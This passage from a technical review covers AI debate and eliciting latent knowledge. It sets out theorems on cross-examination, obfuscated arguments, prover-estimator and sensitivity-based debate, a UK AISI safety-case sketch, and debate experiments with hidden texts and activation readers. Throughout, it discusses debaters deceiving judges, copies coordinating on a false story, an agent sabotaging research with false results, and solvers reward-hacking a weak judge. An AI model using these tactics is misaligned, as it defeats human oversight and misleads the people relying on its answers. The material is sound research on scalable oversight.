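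The formal version concerns a computation that runs for 2ⁿ steps and uses more memory than the judge can read. In the prime-counting game, the debaters could halve the dispute each round because the judge could read a count. Here, a liar can describe the memory at the halfway point vaguely and keep changing which exact contents it meant. Cross-examination lets the opponent ask earlier copies of the liar about single bits. If the answers are consistent, they commit the liar to one version of the whole computation, which must contain a false step small enough for the judge to check.

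Barnes and colleagues claim that this raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. The extra power seems to come from isolating the liar's copies, which act as the separated provers while the opponent chooses the questions. The argument assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows, including how the other's copies would answer, and that both can handle exponentially large objects. Barnes and colleagues also think the game has no equilibrium, and compare it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other and teammates must make the same move without any private way to coordinate. If they are right, training may have no stable strategy to settle on, which would make a theorem about perfect play less reassuring.

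They found cross-examination promising in several practice debates. They aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes with the debate.

The difficulty for ELK is that a human simulator can give a definite answer, and every copy of it will say that the diamond is in the vault. As with the two barristers, the dispute is then about what an activation represents, which the judge can't check.

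### When inspection breaks isolation

Cross-examining a copy of a debater from an earlier moment works as a consistency check only if the copy doesn't know what has happened since then. If debaters can read each other's activations, the copy may gain that knowledge. Whether inspection undermines the check depends on who can read which activations.

| Reader | What it reads | Effect on the check |
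|---|---|---|
| The questioner | The activations of the copy it questions | Leaves isolation intact and suggests better questions |
| The copy under questioning | The questioner's current activations | Reveals the line of attack, so the copy can adapt its answer |
| One copy | Another copy's activations | Lets the copies coordinate |
| Rival reporters | The same predictor's activations | Gives them a shared basis for the same false story |

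Letting the questioner read the witness's activations may even help. The proof for cross-examination assumes that the honest debater can predict the other's answers, and access to the other's activations could make this assumption more realistic. Mutual inspection is riskier, because the questioner's activations may show the witness which answer the questioner is trying to get. Designers could let each copy of a debater read only what its opponent had computed by the point in the debate that the copy comes from. They would also have to stop copies from reading each other's activations.

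Such rules do not deal with the last row. Theorems about isolated provers usually allow the provers to share random numbers received before questioning, and the predictor's activations can serve the same purpose. ARC's randomising reporter used the activations to pick one of the worlds consistent with the footage. Two reporters that learned the same way of picking would choose the same world and describe it consistently without communicating. Designers can't withhold the activations, because an honest reporter has to read them too. Designers could compare answers about different inputs, where the activations differ, but this brings back the reporter that learns to look consistent.

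### Critics for doubtful labels

A second model can be useful without settling what the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues suggest reducing the labelling mistakes that favour the human simulator by training an AI critic to point out how a person's answer might be wrong, and using only the labels that people remain confident about. A reporter would be penalised only when its answer was unambiguously worse than an alternative.

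This requires much less of the critic than a debate over the diamond would. The critic only has to raise enough doubt for people to set the case aside, not prove that a theft took place. It might point out that the camera's view was blocked for a second, or that a robber could have reached a cable. If it is wrong, the developers lose one example. Even a claim about activations that nobody can verify might be reason enough to leave out a case, if plenty of others remain.

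Christiano and colleagues mention that the error rate might have to be as low as one in a billion for a reporter that needs a billion labels. At that rate, the data would contain one error on average, and the chance of no errors would be about 37%. A reporter that could learn from 10,000 examples would still work with a much higher error rate. Developers could also recheck the few labels that most influence the reporter's answers in confusing cases. A very capable critic might be able to make people doubt anything, so Christiano and colleagues would rely on something like debate or amplification to keep the critic honest.

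Critics improve the training data, but both reporters still fit it equally well. Christiano and colleagues treat getting training to favor the translator as the harder problem. They expect a method that already did so to work despite a few errors in the data.

### Predictions made for unusual reasons

Another narrower task is to detect that a familiar-looking result has an unfamiliar cause. Suppose someone replaces a chair with one that looks identical. Normally, a chair looks the same from one minute to the next because nothing has happened to it, but here it looks the same because someone chose a matching replacement. Christiano and colleagues say that a system need not explain how such a replacement worked, and might even attribute it to chance, as long as it doesn't report that the ordinary explanation holds.

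Christiano and colleagues hoped to use the same idea to tell reporters apart. People expect that a diamond in the room after ten minutes will probably still be there after eleven. A translator's answers might follow this pattern because the predictor has one neuron for each of these two facts and a strong connection between the neurons. A simulator's answers follow it because the simulator searches for a story that people would find coherent. Training could therefore look for a reporter together with the reason its answers are consistent, and favor reasons that lie in the predictor. This was probably the approach they were most excited about in 2021, though they had no good definition of a "reason".

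ARC's later work on this idea is known as mechanistic anomaly detection. It includes the 2022 test for gliders, which flags cases that an explanation of the training data does not cover.

In a debate, this would let the opponent show that the forecast of a safe diamond normally changes when someone alters a certain group of activations, but doesn't this time, without having to persuade the judge that an activation means "theft". The judge could repeat the test on trusted software without knowing what the activations represent. But the forecast might also have an unusual cause if a guard had moved the diamond to another pedestal or an engineer had replaced the camera, and the judge could not tell from the test alone which of these had happened.

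## What the theorems on debate assume about access to knowledge

The results about PSPACE and NEXP assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who always find the flaw in a false argument. Real debaters often can't, so later theorems must specify what the debaters know and what the judge can check. No debater in these theorems can read its opponent's activations. The theorems show how much improving the rules can achieve without inspection, and where a judge would still have to trust someone's account of what a model knows.

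### Flaws that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano hypothesise that there are broadly two ways to know something. One is to reason step by step, as in logic or arithmetic. The other is to learn from data and generalise, as an experienced doctor does to recognise a disease at a glance. Debate checks step-by-step reasoning. Barnes and Christiano had hoped it could also check what a model had learned from data, as long as there was some argument for it whose steps people could follow, even if the whole argument was far too long to write out.

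Their debates between people undermined this hope, because dishonest debaters could build arguments with an error that nobody could locate. In a simplified example, the question is whether RSA-2048, a very large number used in cryptography, has any prime factors. The honest debater cites a test showing that it does, with a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that no prime factor lies below X and none lies above it. At least one of these claims is false, but a debater who could always tell which one would be able to factor the number. The honest debater can therefore only reply that there must be an error somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof. Any step the judge checks is always correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one.

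Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, since the honest debater could explain that an error in its proof would be much easier to find than a factor. But they could build less obvious versions for every physics question they studied. To do this, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong, argues that the subclaim supports the answer, and repeats. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is 1 in 1,024. The debater's argument therefore almost certainly has at least one false premise, but the debater doesn't know which premises are false.

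### Reading disbelief

In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know the conclusion is false. An opponent who could prove that the speaker disbelieves its conclusion would not need to find the flaw in the argument, so inspection looks like a natural remedy.

What the opponent could read in the speaker's activations depends on how the speaker built the argument. If the speaker followed the recipe, its activations might represent a subclaim as 50% likely even though it asserts that subclaim confidently. But if the argument has 1,000 steps and exactly one is false, the speaker can be 99.9% sure of each step, and an honest debater with a long argument might be no surer. The opponent would then have to read what the speaker believes about the conclusion instead.

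It would not be enough to show that the speaker reached its view through different reasoning from what it gave the judge. Barnes and Christiano point out that honest debaters often do this too. An expert may rely on concepts and instincts that a layperson lacks, and must then either justify them or make a longer argument without them.

So the judge would have to trust that a particular internal state represents the debater's own belief about the conclusion. A judge who could trust such a reading would hardly need the debate, because reading either debater's belief about the original question would answer it. Inspection used this way defeats obfuscated arguments only if someone has already solved ELK, at least for the question at hand.

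Inspection could still lead to something the judge can check. If the opponent found the test for prime factors by inspecting the speaker's activations, the judge could run it. But if the speaker's disbelief comes from a pattern it learned over millions of examples, there may be no test to run. Barnes and Christiano conclude that supervising decisions based on such knowledge requires either a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws, or a reason to trust what models learn from data. The later theorems restrict the arguments. Finding a reason to trust what models learn is close to the task of ELK.

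### Probabilities instead of flaws

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes prover-estimator debate, in which one debater, Alice (the prover), answers the question and splits her argument into subclaims. The other, Bob (the estimator), only has to give probabilities for the subclaims, not find a flaw. Alice picks the subclaim on which the debate continues and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

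The rounds count down from d to 0, and Alice's reward in round k is

rₖ = ρ⁻ᵏ × a × (m − p).

Here p is the probability Bob gave earlier to the claim under discussion. Alice sets a to −1 for "too high", 1 for "too low" and 0 for "about right". The protocol draws answers to the subclaims from Bob's new probabilities, and m is 1 if those answers make the claim true and 0 otherwise. Bob receives −rₖ. If he first gave a claim 90% but his probabilities for its subclaims imply only 60%, Alice earns 0.3 on average, before scaling, by saying "too high". The factor ρ⁻ᵏ makes later rounds worth more, so Bob still loses overall if he lies early and tells the truth later. Alice also gets a small reward at the start when her answer matches one drawn from Bob's initial estimate.

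Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument that a number has no prime factors by dividing the candidates into ten ranges and claiming that each is empty. Bob knows that exactly one range contains a factor, but not which one. He defeats the argument by reporting his uncertainty honestly, giving each claim a 90% chance of being true but giving no chance to all ten being true. If Alice picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so she earns nothing on average.

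This makes it harder for an honest Alice to win, because Bob can cast a little doubt on many true subclaims at once. Her argument therefore has to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If Alice can find only unstable arguments, she may lose even when she is right. The July 2026 revision of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

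According to the corrected theorem, an honest Alice who knows the answers and has a stable argument earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice might adopt, there is also a Bob who holds her average earnings to at most

P(Alice's answer is right)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is an error that Bob can shrink by computing more. With ρ at 4 and d at 3, an Alice who always answers correctly earns at least 1/256, and one who is right 90% of the time earns at most 0.9/256 plus η. She therefore does best by being right on nearly all questions. This guarantee is an average over questions, so the payoffs may still favour a wrong answer to a particular one. It also depends on Alice committing to a strategy and Bob then finding a good response to it.

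The proof constructs that Bob with a procedure that requires the true answers, so nobody could run it. The proof shows that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but not that training will find him. The bound on his size includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per step. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion.

Under the theorem's definition of knowledge, Alice's side knows the answers if one of its available strategies answers every question in the decomposition correctly. As in Christiano's work on universality, a network whose activations represent a theft that it cannot put into words does not count as knowing about the theft. If some network of the same size could translate those activations, the available strategies might include one that does. But training would find that strategy only if the judge's verdicts rewarded its answers.

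### A guarantee for each question

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the averaging over questions. In its protocol, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and answers each one, and her answers must imply the claim. Bob checks how sensitive the claim is to errors in those answers. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate moves to that subclaim. After d rounds, a person judges the remaining subclaim.

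The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. To calculate it, Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that every set of errors that would overturn the claim has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. If Alice's claim is false and Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, he picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ.

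Li and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that is true if most published papers on a subject support it. The table applies their definition to 99 papers and adds, for comparison, a claim that depends on a single fact.

| Alice's argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Bob's chance of picking a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers agree, and a majority is enough | 17 | 3.9 | At least 26% |
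| 50 of 99 papers agree, and a majority is enough | 1 | 50 | At least 2% |
| All 99 papers agree, and all must | 1 | 99 | At least 1% |
| One fact decides the claim | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Over d rounds, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. If ρ is at most 4 and there are three rounds, that probability is at least 1 in 64, so 293 debates are enough to catch a false claim with 99% probability. Checking every branch of the argument would mean judging 99³ subclaims, or nearly a million. The guarantee holds for every question, and each debater does best by following the protocol honestly, whatever the other does.

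Bob only has to understand how Alice's argument fits together. He doesn't have to know which of her answers are false, or even whether any are. But an honest Alice must still be able to answer every subclaim, so this theorem, like the earlier one, doesn't cover knowledge that a model cannot state.

The last row of the table covers the dispute over whether an active feature represents theft or glare. If the verdict on the vault depends on that question alone, ρ is 1, so the argument easily passes the sensitivity test and Bob sends the judge straight to that question. The theorem then treats the human answer as correct, because Li and colleagues model human judgement as an oracle, a function that takes a question and returns a verdict, and define the right answer at the end of each branch as whatever this oracle returns. If people would say "glare", the protocol rewards the debater who says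 "glare". A guarantee for every question is therefore still weaker than ARC's standard for ELK, which requires the method to work even where people would judge wrongly.

### Whose black box

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this general kind can do much better. Suppose every step of an argument has sensitivity of at least ρ and every branch ends in a different question. A checker that gives the right verdict with probability 1 − ε, however people would answer those questions, must then ask people at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ of them. With ρ = 4, d = 3 rounds and ε = 10%, that is at least 52 questions. The bound holds even if the checker sees the whole argument, has help from an honest Bob and can question Alice without limit.

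The proof treats human judgement as a black box, so the checker can obtain verdicts but cannot see how people reach them. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires relaxing this assumption. In complexity theory, protocols become much stronger when they can use the code of the verifier's computation. But Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement, and they leave open whether some other relaxation would help.

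The black box in this result is the judge rather than the debaters, so the lower bound does not show that debaters must read each other's activations or that doing so would be enough.

Inspecting the debaters would change a different part of the model, which Li and colleagues do not analyse. In their proof, Alice can send the same messages whether or not her claim is true, so her messages don't reveal whether it is, but her activations might. If she knows which final subclaim is false, an opponent who can read this from her activations could send the judge directly to that subclaim, and the judge would need one question to expose her instead of dozens. In an obfuscated argument, Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so the opponent couldn't read its location from her activations, and the number of questions would stay the same.

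### Information a prover leaks or hides

A debater who wins with accurate statements can still choose which ones to make. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies what this freedom allows. In its example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe. The debater chooses evidence that shows this but also suggests that neglected maintenance caused the damage, although nobody had asked about the cause.

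The proof covers a version of debate in which Alice defends a claim about a long random computation. In each of T rounds, she reports the probability that the next bit is 1, and Bob can challenge a report that looks wrong. An honest Alice estimates each probability by sampling. A leaking Alice adds a small amount Δ to every estimate if some hidden hypothesis is true and subtracts Δ if it is false. As long as Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is a precision setting of at least 150, her chance of winning hardly changes. But the information that the transcript reveals about the hypothesis grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it reaches a fixed share of the total information about the hypothesis.

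The leak is slow. When d is 150, Δ has to be below 1/2,400, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million rounds. Holland and colleagues also describe a partial remedy that lets Bob challenge the average error over a window of recent rounds. If the window is long enough to detect the bias, the leaking debater wins at most 1 time in 150, and an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time.

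This theorem concerns what a transcript reveals rather than what a model leaves out, which is the subject of ELK. It does show that a debater can omit relevant information even when its reports are accurate and the verdict is correct. It does not show whether inspection would help, because it assumes that each debater's strategy depends only on the question and the messages it has seen. An opponent with access to Alice's activations might find a state that pushes all her reports in the same direction, but the judge would still have to trust the opponent about which hypothesis that state represents.

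A result in cryptography may look more encouraging, because it limits what a prover can keep secret. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies whether an AI system can prove a claim that depends on confidential data without revealing the data. For example, a company might want to show a partner that a secret molecule passes certain laboratory tests. In a zero-knowledge proof, the partner would learn only that the molecule passes them.

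Chiesa and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general when the proof depends on an outside source of answers, such as a laboratory or a human judge. They construct a computation that works like a table with a row for every possible molecule and a column for every test. The claim to be proved is that some molecule passes all the tests. The partner can't trust results passed on by the company, which could have altered them, and can't request a test without naming the molecule. Any reliable proof must therefore let the partner recover the molecule or another one that passes. The result extends to debate, including when only the honest debater knows the secret.

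This theorem doesn't imply that a dishonest debater must reveal what it knows. The prover reveals its secret evidence for a true claim because the verifier can't check the claim without it. A debater who says that a stolen diamond is safe isn't using the theft as evidence, so the proof doesn't show that it must reveal the theft. The theorem also concerns data that a verifier would recognise as a valid answer, not the meaning of activations.

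Chiesa and colleagues avoid the impossibility by having the outside source digitally sign each answer. Signatures might also make some checkable pointers more reliable. If the scale under the diamond signed its readings, a debater could not forge one, but a thief could still cause a misleading reading.

### What must hold beyond the theorems

UK AISI has sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting) that uses debate, with the prover-estimator version in mind. The sketch covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. A developer would have to show that training has reached something close to the debate game's equilibrium, that debaters in equilibrium mostly give correct answers, that this stays true after deployment, and that the remaining errors cannot cause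 a disaster. The table lists the main conditions behind these claims and compares each with ELK.

| Condition | What could go wrong | Is it ELK? |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration guarantees | A debater avoids certain winning arguments, so training never reinforces them | No |
| Stable arguments | Small errors in subclaims overturn the conclusion | No |
| Faithful simulated judges | A model that stands in for people misrepresents their verdicts | No |
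| Low stakes and continued training | One error does great harm, or the agent changes after deployment | No |
| Sound human judgements | People make the same mistakes again and again | Partly |
| Arguments for learned knowledge | The debater knows something that it can't turn into a manageable argument | Largely |

Exploration guarantees concern whether a debater is passing up reward, not what it knows about the world. They may look like ELK because UK AISI expects them to require new techniques for examining a model's internals, but one proposed test doesn't use internals at all. Developers hold Alice fixed and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't avoiding good strategies. If the judge believes the camera, though, thorough exploration would only make the debaters better at exploiting that belief.

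The low-stakes condition makes the task easier than ELK. The agent works in an isolated data centre that developers regularly reset. UK AISI argues that serious sabotage would take many bad actions, so training can correct a few errors before they add up. In ELK's vault example, however, approving a single bad plan loses the diamond, and UK AISI accepts that its argument does not cover cases like this.

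The condition on human judgement combines several problems. Some, such as emotional appeals, faulty reasoning and well-known biases, have nothing to do with latent knowledge. Better procedures might reduce these, as might a rule letting debaters block questions that people tend to get wrong. The condition becomes ELK when the judge has to decide what an activation represents, or whether a convincing picture is real. Blocking these questions would prevent wrong verdicts but leave the question about the diamond unanswered. UK AISI suggests comparing human judgements with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but notes that the results may not carry over to questions nobody can check. Training a reporter on easy cases has the same difficulty.

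Even a few wrong verdicts could lead debaters to make many more mistakes. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) note that earlier theorems assume a known judge, whereas real debaters have to learn the judge's standards from verdicts. They construct learning problems in which the best possible learner makes d mistakes when every verdict is correct, but at least on the order of d × k mistakes when k verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answers, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes, plus a term that matters less over time. The d × k result is a worst case for specially constructed problems, but it suggests that a low error rate among judges does not guarantee a low error rate in what debaters learn.

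UK AISI comes closest to naming ELK when it discusses whether training can reach the equilibrium. It warns that turning latent knowledge a model acquired through heuristics into step-by-step arguments might take very large trees of subclaims. It also says that some truths might be knowable only from experience of many examples. It thinks this is especially plausible in AI research, where good judgement about what to try next is hard to defend by deduction.

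Lechner and colleagues give a reason to think such knowledge is common. They argue that AI systems are unlikely to surpass people by solving the hardest PSPACE problems, and more likely to do it by learning facts about the world that people don't know. AlphaFold, for example, seems to solve a very hard computational problem, probably because it has learned which proteins occur in nature. If they are right, much of what a judge would want to learn from a superhuman debater is knowledge of this kind, but the theorems give their strongest guarantees for step-by-step reasoning.

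## Debate experiments with passages the judge cannot read

The theorems assume an honest debater that can answer questions about what it knows. Experiments can show how much of a real model's knowledge reaches the judge, but they need questions that the debaters can answer and the judge can't, with answers the experimenters can grade. A common method is to give the debaters a text that the judge can't read.

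### A story only the debaters have read

The text is usually a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research. Researchers hope that a judge who hasn't read the story will do as well after a debate as someone who has.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. For each question, one model debater argued for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong answer. In each of three rounds, both debaters wrote up to 150 words without seeing what the other was writing. The judge read the question, the two answers and the debate, then chose an answer.

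The debaters can quote the story. A program compares each quotation with the text and marks it as verified only if it matches exactly. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations.

A verified quotation is a checkable pointer, because the judge can use it without trusting the debater who found it. Suppose the debaters disagree about whether a captain sold his ship or lost it in a storm. A line in which he counts the buyer's money is evidence that he sold it, whichever debater quotes it. The line could mislead if the captain is dreaming, but the opponent can then quote the line in which he wakes up.

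The same program could verify a quotation from a network's activations. For instance, it could confirm that a certain number in the twentieth layer was 3.2 when the debater spoke. But the judge can't read that number the way they would read a sentence, so the debater would have to explain what it means, and the program can't check the explanation.

### How much debate helped

Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser, the consultant. The consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right half the time. The table gives the share of questions judges answered correctly.

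| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | After reading the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more |

By Khan and colleagues' own measure, debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between a model judge with no help and one that had read the story. For human judges, the share depends on how well people who had read the story would score. It is 97% if they would score 89%, as readers did in an earlier test, and 70% if they would score 100%. Human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters between rounds.

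More persuasive debaters also made judges more accurate. Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by having each model write up to 32 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. This helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent, but in consultancy it helped models defending wrong answers more, and judges became less accurate. The debate result supports the claim by Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when both sides can quote the evidence. But developers had trained these models to be honest, and the models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, so better liars might have misled judges more often.

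Khan and colleagues also tested arguments and verified quotations separately, using a model as judge. When debaters could only make arguments, the judge's accuracy fell in both debate and consultancy, because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. When debaters could only quote, accuracy was much higher than when they could quote and argue, so the arguments made the judge less accurate and the quotations made up for it.

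Khan and colleagues conclude that debate needs verifiable evidence. Without it, a debater could invent a story in which its answer is correct, and a judge who hasn't read the real story couldn't tell. They add that stronger models may have "parametric knowledge", learned in training and stored in their weights, that no tool can easily cite or verify. The predictor's knowledge of how thieves fool cameras is of this kind.

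The debaters' replies to each other seem to matter less than the evidence. Khan and colleagues found that extra rounds did not make model judges more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports accuracy of 77% with debate, 75% with two consultants who argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, and 68% with a single consultant. Most of the benefit thus came from hearing a case for each answer, and letting the two sides respond added only about two points. Either the debaters weren't refuting each other well or the judge wasn't using their refutations.

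### When nothing is hidden

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, noticed that in Khan and colleagues' results, verifying quotations contributed more to accuracy than argument did. They doubted that people overseeing superhuman AI would have such a tool, so they tested debate on nine tasks, only three of which involved a hidden text. In five others, covering mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, and its only disadvantage, if any, was being a less capable model. The ninth task asked about images that everyone could see.

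Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters, and four models each served as judge. The table shows whether each judge did better after a debate than when it answered alone.

| Judge | Hidden text | No hidden text (five tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

On tasks with no hidden text, the results for the middle two judges are the most informative, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself. Debate gave the middle two little or no help on these tasks. Even when there was a hidden text, every judge did best when it read the text directly.

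Debate beat consultancy on both kinds of task, but Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant defends a wrong answer half the time. According to *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), earlier comparisons also used the wrong measure, because judge accuracy is a fair score for debate but not for consultancy.

Kenton and colleagues also studied cases where the model defended the answer it would have chosen itself. On the five tasks with no hidden text, it chose correctly 84% of the time. When the model argued alone, as a consultant, it convinced the judge about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When the model faced an opponent, the judge caught many more of its wrong answers but accepted somewhat fewer of its right ones. Catching wrong answers matters a great deal if developers train a model on the judge's verdicts, because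 training reinforces any wrong answers the judge accepts.

These tasks are closer to ELK than the hidden stories, because the debater's advantage lies in what it learned in training and there is no text to quote. When debate fails to bring out such knowledge, the judges' mistakes may be partly responsible. Kenton and colleagues read twelve debates about simple logic puzzles in which Gemini Pro 1.5 chose wrongly, and traced eleven of the failures to the judge's mistakes in logic. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw correctly. In those debates, a solution to ELK would not have helped, because the judge had been given the knowledge and failed to use it. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that developers train models more for answering questions directly than for judging debates.

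### Stronger models and trained debaters

Newer experiments show that debate can help a judge even when nothing is hidden from the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle and another decide whether to agree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They tested five pairs of models and scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Judges scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy for three pairs, and there was no difference for the other two. The consultant defended its own solution, which makes consultancy a fairer comparison than in the earlier experiments.

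Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked solutions much less often once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The successful critics did something similar to quoting a story, such as giving an input on which a program fails or showing that a proposed rule for a puzzle doesn't fit one of the examples. Finding such a flaw takes skill, but the judge can check it without trusting the critic. Removing the rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference here either.

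Except in the 2024 self-play study, researchers got these results by prompting models to debate, whereas the original proposal was to train them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family to play both a solver of mathematics problems and a critic who tries to convince a weaker judge that the solution is wrong. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The judge never saw the right answers, which the experimenters used only to measure progress.

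Without a critic, the solver soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge's reliability held roughly steady for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the experimenters rewarded right answers directly. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of critiques because in early runs the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. They think debate training will probably produce such tricks unless designers restrict the players. They also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solvers improved but critics learned to win with spurious objections. Competition therefore does not automatically reward the debater who knows more, even in mathematics, where a judge can in principle check every step.

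People may benefit more from debate than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested judges on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as "mirror life", where the debaters had no hidden text to quote. They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not improve it. Among model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

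The result for human judges is the best evidence here that argument can correct a mistaken judge without verified quotations, but it is modest evidence because guessing between two answers would be right half the time. Carro and colleagues reached 65.3% accuracy in one arrangement with several judges by weighting people's votes. That is still far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues' judges achieved with verified quotations, although the questions and the people were different.

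### Debates without internal evidence

As of October 2026, no published debate experiment appears to have given a debater or a judge another model's activations or the output of an interpretability tool. The existing results therefore provide no direct evidence about whether inspection would help.

Some related studies use internal evidence without this kind of debate. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) examines 64 models that compare pairs of answers. A small probe on a judge's activations often matched people's preferences when the judge's verdict did not, so the activations may contain useful information that the verdict doesn't reflect. Most of this advantage disappeared on tasks where superficial features of the answers did not predict people's preferences. The study also evaluated the probe by its agreement with people, so a probe that did well could still repeat their mistakes about a stolen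 diamond.

In *Latent Debate* (2025), "debate" means agreement and disagreement among the internal states of a single model, with no opposing debaters. The aim is to explain the model's decisions and detect its false statements. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 survey of earlier work mentions models that debated in raw embeddings (lists of numbers that represent pieces of text) instead of words. The models sent each other these embeddings as messages, so neither inspected anything its opponent had not sent.

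The experiments often hide reasoning that a debater could read without any tools. Khan and colleagues gave each debater a private scratchpad, and in the 2026 training experiment neither the opponent nor the judge saw a player's reasoning. Showing a debater its opponent's notes would be a simple first test of inspection, but it would leave out the hardest part of ELK, because the notes are already in English and a model may not write down everything it knows.

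### Known answers and shared concepts

In most of these experiments, the rules assign one debater to defend the right answer, so the experiments don't test whether a debater would volunteer the truth when agreeing with a lie earned more reward. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment could agree or disagree, but they had not been trained with rewards to do either. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge.

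The experimenters also had to know the right answers to score the judges. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader given unlimited time had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. On these questions, a human who read the whole story would reach the true answer, so the experiment can't distinguish a human simulator from a direct translator.

These tasks have no counterpart to ontology mismatch either. People wrote the stories for other people, and the mathematics, programs and puzzles use concepts that people invented. Once a debater finds the right line, the judge can understand it. In the Game of Life, by contrast, the judge could read every cell and still not be able to tell whether a boat was a D.

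## Experiments in which one model reads another's activations

To use an opponent's activations in an argument, a debater would have to turn them into claims in English. Researchers have trained language models to do this since 2024, though not yet in debates. The trained model, or reader, takes activations from another model, the target, and describes them or answers questions about them. A reader is in effect a working version of ELK's reporter. Like the reporter, it may report what the target represents, or it may only work out what an observer would conclude from the target's input, as a human simulator does.

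### How researchers train a reader

Two early methods, Patchscopes and SelfIE, require no special training. They insert one of the target's activations into a copy of the target, at a place where the copy would normally process a word, and prompt the copy to explain it. LatentQA (2024) added training for the reader, the model that interprets the activations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, a commercial language model writes a control prompt that gives the target some trait, along with a question and answer about the prompt. If the prompt tells the target to talk like a pirate, for example, the question might be about the assistant's tone. The reader then learns to give that answer from the target's activations.

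Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers on a wider range of tasks. An activation oracle's prompt contains a row of placeholder symbols and a question. At each placeholder, after the oracle's second layer, the researchers add an activation v from the target to the oracle's own activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖.

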